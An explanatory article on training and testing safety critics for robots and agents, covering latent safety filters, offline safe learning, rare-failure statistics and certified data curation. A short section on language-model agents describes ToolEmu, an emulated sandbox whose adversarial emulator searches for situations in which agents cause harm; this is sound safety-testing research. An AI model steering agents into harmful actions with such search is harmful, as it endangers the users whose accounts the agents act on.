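When a robot lifts an open bag of sweets, it is hard to write down which movements will spill them, but easy to recognise a spill in a picture. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) use the fact that such failures are easy to recognise to build what they call latent safety filters.

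Their world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and predicts how z changes after an action. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier ℓ(z) learns to output positive numbers for safe images and negative numbers for failures. The critic then trains entirely on the world model's predictions, using Fisac and colleagues' equation with ℓ(z) in place of the distance to failure.

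In the first experiment, each training rollout starts from a recorded image, because an arbitrary list of numbers might not correspond to any real scene. The rollout stops after 25 steps so that the predictions don't drift too far from the data.

That experiment used a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, with a state small enough for an exact solution on a grid. The world model was trained on 2,000 trajectories of random steering. The critic had a miss rate of about 1.4% and a false-alarm rate of about 2.7%. A critic that knew the car's exact position and dynamics had a miss rate of about 5% and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, so working from images lost little accuracy.

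Nakamura and colleagues then removed all right turns from the data, which made the critic too cautious. It rated states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car, because the model had been trained without any right turns.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. In one recorded failure, the red blocks had fallen by step 28, but the critic's value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the task policy knocked over a block in 36% of runs without a filter and in 20% with the latent filter. With SQRL, the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, trained in the same world model, the rate was 28% at a threshold of 0.1, which is only four more failures in 50 runs than with the latent filter. At a threshold of 0.05, SQRL's rate fell to 22%, but the robot failed to finish in 70% of runs.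 With the latent filter, no run went unfinished.

### The bag of sweets

For the real robot, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them. In 150, a person made it pick up the bag without spilling, and in the other 150 (about 12% of the total), the person spilled sweets on purpose. People labelled the images by hand.

To test the filter, they trained a poor task policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted a sealed bag by its closed end. Lifting an open bag this way usually causes a spill. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, which matches a drop from 11 of 15 runs to 4. With the filter, all but one of the failed runs lost less than 5% of the sweets, whereas without it the robot often lost about 85%. The filter did not hinder a good task policy, which dropped only one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

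With four failures in 15 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 55%. The result shows that the filter helps a bad policy, but the robot is still far from reliable.

This method produces new ways of reaching a known kind of failure. The model can combine recorded movements into a spill that nobody staged, but the classifier detects it only because people supplied images of similar spills.

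### When the model predicts an escape

A hazard missing from the training data makes the critic too optimistic, unlike a missing escape route. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car that has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The training data contain no example of the car entering the rectangle. When the model simulates the car doing so, it predicts that the car will suddenly jump to a safe position elsewhere. A critic trained on such predictions learns that driving into the rectangle is harmless.

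Looking for strange predicted states would not catch this, because the predicted position after the jump looks perfectly normal. The problem is the transition that led there. Seo and colleagues therefore train several networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action, and measure how much they disagree:

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

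Here H is the entropy of a prediction. If every network predicts that the cart slips with probability 0.1, the two terms are equal and u is 0, even though the outcome is random. If one of two networks predicts a slip with probability 1 and the other with probability 0, each prediction has zero entropy but their average has an entropy of about 0.69, so u is about 0.69. So u is high when the networks haven't learned how likely a slip is, but not when the outcome is merely random.

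The filter treats a transition as a failure if u is above a threshold ε, even if the predicted state looks safe. The critic's safety margin becomes

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive weight. Because the critic looks ahead, it steers the robot away before it reaches an unfamiliar situation, instead of just raising an alarm there.

Seo and colleagues set ε using conformal prediction. They measure u on recorded trajectories held out from training and choose ε so that, with a chosen probability, u stays below it for a familiar transition. This limits how often the filter rejects familiar situations, but it does not limit how often unfamiliar ones get through, because there are no unfamiliar examples to calibrate on.

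Seo and colleagues report that the filter prevents failures even when the world model has learned from limited data. They tested it on three camera-based tasks in simulation and on a real robot arm, including a game of Jenga in which a person steers the arm. A Jenga tower can fall in far more ways than anyone could record, so the game suits a method that avoids the unfamiliar. The method has the same drawback as others that treat unfamiliar actions as unsafe, though probably to a lesser degree, because if the networks have learned how the cart moves, their predictions for "out" can be similar even in places where no driver chose it.

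The networks can agree and still be wrong, since they all learned from the same data. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, point out that disagreement can stay small while the predictions differ from what the robot observes. Their filter measures that difference as the robot acts. It draws a region around the predicted latent state, enlarges the region when recent predictions have been poor, and uses the lowest safety value inside it. The filter is therefore cautious only while the model is predicting badly. They report significantly fewer failures than with earlier latent filters, both in simulation and on hardware, without a loss in task completion.

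This correction takes effect only after some wrong predictions. It should work well for a lasting change, such as a more slippery floor, but it can't help if the first wrong prediction is fatal.

### Correcting the model on the real robot

Another remedy is to let the robot collect new data. In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025) train a policy offline with a world model and then fine-tune both on the real task.

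During offline training, the learner also estimates u(s), which here means the probability that the policy will violate a constraint at some point after state s. The policy learns to imitate recorded actions, but gives each one a weight

w = (1 − u) · exp(β₁ · Aʳ) + u · exp(−β₂ · Aᶜ)

Aʳ and Aᶜ are the action's advantages in reward and cost, meaning how much more of each it brings than the policy's average action in that state, and β₁ and β₂ are constants. The policy mostly copies actions with high rewards where a violation is unlikely, and actions with low costs where one is likely.

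For fine-tuning, the learner freezes this policy and trains a second one. At each step both propose an action, and the agent picks one at random, with a higher probability for the action whose estimated reward is high relative to its estimated cost. The agent can therefore still use the old policy's actions while the new policy is learning.

The offline data for five simulated tasks with camera images consisted of 600 trajectories per task, 200 each from a safe, an unsafe and a random policy. Fine-tuning raised the reward in every task and lowered the cost, in one case from 18.1 to 0.1 per episode. When the data contained too many safe trajectories, the final policy earned high rewards but often violated the constraints, and with too many unsafe ones it became too cautious to explore. Cao and colleagues attribute both problems to the world model, which predicts costs poorly when the data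 are unbalanced.

On a real robot arm, the task was to reach a target without touching obstacles. Of the 200 recorded trajectories, 50 touched an obstacle. The team then changed the obstacles' shape, the target's shape or the number of obstacles, and let the robot practise:

| New task | Violations before | Violations during fine-tuning | Violations after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
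| 1 | 50% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 65% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 50% |

Each rate comes from 20 tests. Fine-tuning clearly helped, but the robot still hit something in at least a fifth of the tests, so the paper's statement that FOSP can learn these tasks with "zero constraint violations" does not match its measurements. Practice was also unsafe, since at a collision rate of 40 to 45%, the 40 practice runs per task would have included 16 to 18 collisions. Touching a block on a table does little damage, but this learning process would be unacceptable if each collision broke the arm.

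### Language-model agents

Developers of language models face the same choice between records and simulated failures. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used records of human judgements. People compared pairs of answers from a language model, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and also marked each answer as safe or unsafe. A cost model learned from these labels to give unsafe answers a positive score and safe ones a negative score. The researchers then trained the language model to be helpful, using a Lagrange multiplier to weight a penalty on expected cost. The cost model scores complete answers, so it is a learned failure indicator rather than a forecast of an action's consequences.

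Forecasts matter more when a language model acts as an agent, for example by sending emails or moving money through software tools. Letting it make mistakes with real accounts would be harmful, and building a realistic copy of every tool takes a lot of work. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced an alternative called ToolEmu, in which a second language model reads a tool's description and writes the output that the tool might return. Another version of this emulator searches for situations in which the agent is likely to cause harm, much like the opponent in ISAACS. A separate language model then evaluates whether the agent did something dangerous.

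The emulator serves as PROCO's dynamics model does, and the judge as its cost function does, so either can be wrong. For example, an emulated bank might accept a transfer that the real one would block. People who checked the failures ToolEmu found considered 68.8% of them realistic. If a developer trained a risk predictor on these failures without checking them, about three in ten of its examples of danger would be wrong. The 68.8% figure also doesn't measure how many real dangers the emulator never produced.

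## How many failures each method needs and how well they cover the danger

Each source of failures has different costs, and some of them appear only after the critic is in use.

### What to count

The total cost of a critic is roughly

F · c_F + H · c_H + S + G · c_G + A · c_A

F is the number of real failures, H the hours people spend staging failures and labelling data, S the cost of building a simulator, G the hours of computing, and A the number of harmless actions the finished critic blocks. Each c is the price of one unit.

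Suppose a team wants 300 examples of failure. Staging each one takes ten minutes, labour costs $50 an hour, and a simulator would take 1,000 hours to build. Staging them all costs $2,500 plus the damage, while the simulator costs $50,000 plus some computing. The simulator is cheaper if each failure does more than about $160 of damage, which is likely for a crashed car but not for a toppled block.

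Sometimes a team can make failures less damaging. In a second experiment on their surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues replaced the physical obstacles with an invisible forbidden zone. Entering it counted as a violation but broke nothing, and the team could pretrain the critic on 10,000 transitions.

The last term, over-caution, is easy to overlook because nothing breaks. The filter in *FAITH* runs 50 times per second, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means a needless intervention every two seconds on average. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that policies learned from fixed data are often either unsafe or too cautious, largely because a policy is hard to evaluate on data that another policy collected.

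Papers usually report the number of transitions, which is a poor guide to how many failures a method needs or how well those failures cover the danger. A robot recorded 50 times per second produces five times as many transitions as one recorded 10 times per second, from the same events. Counting violations can also mislead, because a fallen robot adds a violation at every step. The 2,400 violations in Luo and colleagues' small dataset for the two-legged runner may come from no more than about 40 falls, one per episode. The number of separate failures and the number of different ways of failing are more informative.

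### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose one logged episode in 10,000 ends in failure. Collecting 300 failures then takes about 3 million episodes. If each episode lasts a minute, that would take one robot 5.7 years of non-stop work, or a hundred robots three weeks.

A developer might want 300 failures just to test the critic. If its true miss rate is m, it catches n independent failures in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. For a critic that catches all 300, the 95% upper bound on m is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

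(1 − m)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so m ≈ 0.01

If the critic misses none of n failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 failures with no misses, or 30 million episodes if one in 10,000 ends in failure. With 300 failures, the bound is about 1% if the critic misses none and about 2.6% if it misses three.

The failures must also be independent. If 300 failures come from 30 spots on one test track, with ten nearly identical crashes at each, they give little more information than 30 independent failures, and the bound is 9.5%.

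The failures used to test a critic must also be new to it. Xue and colleagues checked their failure program on 100 unsafe samples that had helped to select it, so a perfect score on them is only weak evidence. A perfect score on 100 new failures would put an upper bound of about 3% on the miss rate.

Staging failures greatly reduces the number of transitions needed. About 11% of the transitions in the surgical robot's dataset contained a violation, so at that rate, collecting 300 violations takes fewer than 3,000 transitions. But the resulting miss rate applies only to the kinds of failure that people staged.

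### The coverage ratio

Even a log with many failures may have few from the regions that the deployed policy visits most. The coverage ratio of a region is the share of time that the deployed policy spends there, divided by the region's share of the data. If the policy spends 5% of its time close to an obstacle and only 0.05% of the log comes from there, the ratio is 100. Getting 500 examples from that region would take 10,000 transitions recorded from the policy itself, or a million from the log.

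The ratio can be much larger. If the careful cart driver starts five steps from the drop and each ride lasts 100 steps, only about one recorded step in 59,000 starts two steps from the drop. A driver who goes "out" whenever a filter with a threshold of 0.05 allows it spends about half his time two steps from the drop, so the ratio is almost 30,000.

Offline reinforcement-learning theory uses the largest such ratio over all states and actions, C, to limit how far errors can grow. Let e(s, a) be the amount by which the critic's estimate differs from the right-hand side of its own equation. The error in a policy's estimated risk is the sum of these differences along the policy's path, with later ones discounted. The discounts add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the average size of e on that path. No state or action is more than C times as common there as in the data,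 so the average of e² is at most C times its average in the data. This gives

error in the policy's risk ≤ √C · ē / (1 − γ)

where ē is the root of the average e² in the data. With γ = 0.99 and ē = 0.0005, the bound is 0.05 if C = 1 and 0.5 if C = 100. If ē² shrinks in proportion to the amount of data, a log with C = 100 needs 100 times as much data for the same bound, which agrees with the simple count above. The bound still gives no protection for actions that the log lacks.

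Theorists have shown that a learner maximizing reward needs data covering one good policy, rather than every policy, if it assigns low value to unfamiliar actions. This result is less useful for a safety filter, which must also evaluate bad actions.

Many methods keep the learned policy close to the one that produced the log. In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) first train a policy to reduce cost and then fine-tune it for reward, limiting its average KL divergence from the logging policy in both stages. They derive bounds on safety violations and on the amount of data needed, and say such guarantees remain underexplored for offline safe learning.

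However, a small KL divergence can hide a large coverage ratio. If a policy chooses an action 5% of the time that makes up 0.05% of the log, and otherwise behaves like the log, the divergence is only

0.05 · ln(100) + 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.9995) ≈ 0.18

The rare action barely affects the average, although it may be the one that causes the accident.

### Measuring a critic's errors

The share of a critic's alarms that are correct depends on how common danger is, even though its miss rate and false-alarm rate don't. Suppose a critic flags every dangerous action and 1% of safe ones. If one action in ten is dangerous, as in a staged test set, about 92% of its alarms are correct. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, only about 1% are.

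Calculating either rate also requires knowing which actions are truly dangerous. For small systems, a critic can be compared with an exact solution. Xue and colleagues instead compared their critic with a version of FISOR trained on a large amount of unsafe data. Their critic almost never rated a state as safe when this reference critic rated it as unsafe. But the reference critic is also learned, so the test can't reveal mistakes that both critics make.

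If a designer sets a risk threshold, the critic should also be calibrated, so that about 5% of actions with an estimated risk near 5% lead to failure. (If the critic discounts, a failure n steps later counts as γⁿ in this check.) Among 1,000 such actions, the observed share will usually be within 1.4 percentage points of the true one. At the threshold of 0.0005 that Bharadhwaj and colleagues' rule can produce, 1,000 actions would most likely include no failures, and a useful check would take hundreds of thousands of actions. Calibration alone isn't enough, since a critic that gives every action the average risk is calibrated but doesn't distinguish safer actions from riskier ones.

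Selecting training data by its outcome can make a critic miscalibrated. Suppose a learner keeps only the careful driver's rides that ended in a fall. The cart slips in 90% of the remaining steps, although its true slip rate is 10%, and the critic learns that "in" always leads to a fall, from any position. Zhang and colleagues kept only the last 100 transitions before each violation, which would overstate risk in a very random system. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose where to start and which way to steer, which doesn't have this effect because the physics still determines what happens next.

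A designer who doesn't trust the critic's risk estimates can set the threshold with conformal prediction. Suppose there are 300 failures that were not used to train the critic. The designer sorts the critic's estimates for the actions that led to them, then blocks every action rated at or above the third lowest. If the next failure comes from the same source, its estimate is equally likely to take any of the 301 places in the order, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 3/301, or about 1%. With fewer than 99 failures, this method can't guarantee a 1% miss rate without blocking everything.

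Conformal prediction does not guarantee a low rate of false alarms. If the third-lowest estimate is 0.001, the filter blocks every action rated 0.001 or higher, and the robot may hardly move.

### Tests with the same blind spots

Developers often hold back part of their training data as a test set. If no driver in the log ever went "out" at one step from the drop, the test set doesn't contain that move either. A critic that rates the move's risk at 0.02 can still pass the test with no misses.

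Simulators have the same problem. The critic trained on the drier simulated platform would pass every calibration test in simulation, even though it greatly underestimates the risk on the wetter real platform.

A better test uses a source that did not supply the training data. Srinivasan and colleagues ran a limited version of this test by increasing the friction of their four-legged robot's feet after pre-training, and their method still worked. Such a test covers only the changes its designers think of.

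The critic also changes which situations it has to judge, because blocking an action leads the agent to a different state. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes an agent whose safe controller intervened often and whose training gradually diverged, with a large critic error. The paper attributes the divergence to sudden switches between the learning policy's transitions and the safe controller's, which are hard for a neural network to fit.

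Failures during deployment are therefore a biased sample of the critic's mistakes. In the block task with the moving arm, the recovery policy was active in 27% of the violations when it used a planner, and in 55% when it was trained directly. The critic could still have caught most of the danger in the first case. Suppose 1,000 dangerous actions come up, the critic misses 10, and the recovery policy fails after 10 of the 990 warnings. Half of the 20 violations are then misses, although the miss rate is only 1%. Calculating the miss rate also requires knowing how many failures the critic prevented.

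One way to find out is to let the critic rate actions without blocking them, which is acceptable in a simulator or where failures do little harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends checking coverage before deployment and then putting the policy behind a safety layer. It also warns that a policy trained offline has to meet the safety requirements of online control as soon as it starts collecting new data.

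### Certified Safety Curation

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) certifies the training data instead of the critic. It assumes nobody can write down a cost for every transition, but people can say which of two short clips looks safer and occasionally judge whether a whole episode exceeded its cost budget.

The learner first trains a value function V(s) on the comparisons. It models the probability that clip 1 is the safer one as

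1 / (1 + exp(ΣV(clip 2) − ΣV(clip 1)))

where each sum runs over the clip's states. Every trajectory in the log gets its average value as a score. The method keeps the trajectories above a threshold and trains a policy to imitate them.

To set the threshold, someone labels 200 randomly drawn trajectories as within or over budget. The method first tests whether more than a quarter of the best-scoring 15% of the log could be over budget. This selection will contain about 30 of the labelled trajectories. If it contains exactly 30, it passes only if at most 4 are over budget, because if a quarter of the selection were over budget, a sample of 30 would include 4 or fewer such trajectories less than 10% of the time. After a pass, the method tests a larger selection, and it continues until a test fails or the selection reaches 70% of the log. It returns the last selection that passed. If the first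 test fails, it returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

The guarantee is

P(a certificate is issued and the unsafe share exceeds α) ≤ δ

with α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1 in the main experiments. It requires a uniformly random sample from the log, correct labels, and scores and candidate thresholds fixed before the draw. It doesn't require the scores to be good, because poor scores only make a refusal more likely. In repeated draws, the method issued a false certificate at most 7.8% of the time.

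This is weaker than a 90% chance that any given certificate is right. In one walking task, the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of draws, and all of those certificates were wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore also estimate how often certification succeeds and divide δ by that rate. In one navigation task, the rate was 66%, so the chance that a certificate is wrong is at most about 15%. Raising the rate to 90% would take 360 labels.

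On 15 tasks from the public collection, the resulting policies stayed within the average cost budget on 12, but only four of the selections were certified. Imitating all trajectories that were truly within budget also succeeded on 12 tasks, but requires a label for every trajectory. Three methods that use a cost for every transition succeeded on five, four and two tasks. One of them, the constrained decision transformer, stayed within budget in all 36 runs when trained on the certified selections instead.

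A policy trained on certified data can still be unsafe. In a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were over budget, yet the resulting policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. That selection had no certificate, but it met the 25% limit, which is all a certificate would have established about its contents. Across all 15 tasks, about 22% of the policies' episodes were over budget, compared with 63% after imitating the whole log. The labels and comparisons came from the benchmark's cost function, not from people.

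The value function can't replace a safety critic, because it doesn't take actions as input and is reliable only when averaged over a trajectory. Haroon and Fleming found that weighting individual transitions often failed even with exact costs. They illustrate the reason with a corridor where every step offers a safe and a risky action. Suppose a fifth of the recorded agents always act safely and the others choose the safe action 70% of the time. The safe action then makes up 76% of the data at each step. A policy that imitates these frequencies gets through ten steps safely only 6% of the time, although more than 20% of the recorded trajectories were completely safe. Imitating only those safe trajectories solves the problem.

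### What the main studies used

| Study and task | Source | Amount of data | Failures | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, blocks | Staged in simulation | 20,000 transitions | 363 transitions with a violation | Same simulator |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, surgical robot | Staged on the robot | 6,000 transitions | 649 transitions with a violation | Same robot |
| Srinivasan and colleagues, four-legged robot | Simulator rollouts | 500,000 steps | Falls during practice | Same simulator, higher speed |
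| Luo and colleagues, two-legged runner | Simulated logs | About 400,000 transitions per training environment, 40,000 in the new one | 14,000 and 2,400 violations | Simulator with changed dynamics |
| *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, navigation | Simulator rollouts | Sim training, then 1,000 Lab rooms | Collisions during training | New simulated rooms and 30 real runs |
| Xue and colleagues, 17 tasks | Safe logs and a learned model | Public logs without the unsafe data | 100 real failures per task for checking, plus synthetic ones | Same simulators |
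| Nakamura and colleagues, bag of sweets | Recorded on the robot | 1,300 trajectories | 150 staged spills | Same robot |
| Cao, Xin and colleagues, reaching | Recorded on the robot, then practice | 200 trajectories, then 40 runs per new task | 50 trajectories with contact, then 16 to 18 collisions per task | Same robot, changed objects |
| Haroon and Fleming, 15 tasks | Public simulated logs | Clip comparisons and 200 labelled trajectories per task | Trajectories over budget | Same simulators |

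The studies differ in their tasks, networks and definitions of failure, so the table can't show which source needs fewer failures. Every study except *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* tested on the same robot or in the same kind of simulator that supplied its training data. A low fall rate, such as the four-legged robot's 5%, doesn't measure the critic's miss rate.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains the same critic once on a fixed dataset and once on simulator rollouts with the same number of failures, then tests both versions on failures from a third source. Without such an experiment, nobody can say how many simulated failures are as useful for training as one real failure.

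The closest evidence comes from the block task, where removing pretraining did far more harm than stopping later updates, and 1,000 staged transitions were enough. But both kinds of data came from the same simulator, in different amounts and at different stages of training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) compared demonstration sets of equal size but different variety. Agents trained on demonstrations from a few fixed controllers did better at first, but after 50 episodes of further learning, the more varied data led to a larger learned safe set.

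A few experiments vary the amount of unsafe data. As Xue and colleagues restored more of the unsafe data they had removed, their method's cost rose moderately, probably because the policy also imitated some of the unsafe actions. This suggests giving the failures to the critic and keeping them out of the data that the policy imitates. *OSIL* (2026), which learns a cost model from trajectories marked as undesirable, used 5, 10, 20 or 50 of them in one task and beat the comparison methods at every size. Haroon and Fleming built 198 logs with different shares of unsafe trajectories, but only to see when their method issues a certificate, without retraining anything.

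### Choosing a source

Staging failures on the real system is the better choice when each failure does little damage, people know the main ways to fail, and the physics is hard to simulate, as with the bag of sweets. A few hundred failures may be enough if they happen where the agent will work. Thananjeyan and colleagues, for example, started the surgical robot's training runs equally often on the left and right sides of the workspace to reduce errors on unfamiliar states.

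An ordinary log is the better choice when staging failures is unacceptable, no simulator is good enough, and a large fleet has already recorded the accidents. It works best if the new policy will behave much like the old operators, which keeps the coverage ratio small. If the log contains many approaches to danger but no failures, a learned model can generate failures, provided someone can define or recognise one.

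A simulator is the better choice when real failures are expensive, a program can detect them, and the physics is well understood. It is also the only practical way to search for rare combinations of events or to cover the behaviour of an agent that will change a lot. The simulator's error has to be small compared with the risk threshold, because the bound on the critic's error grows with the simulator's error.

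When real failures are scarce but a simulator exists, it usually makes sense to train in the simulator and save the real failures for testing. Three hundred real failures add little to a training set of millions of simulated ones, but as a test set they can show whether the critic misses more than about 1% of failures in deployment.
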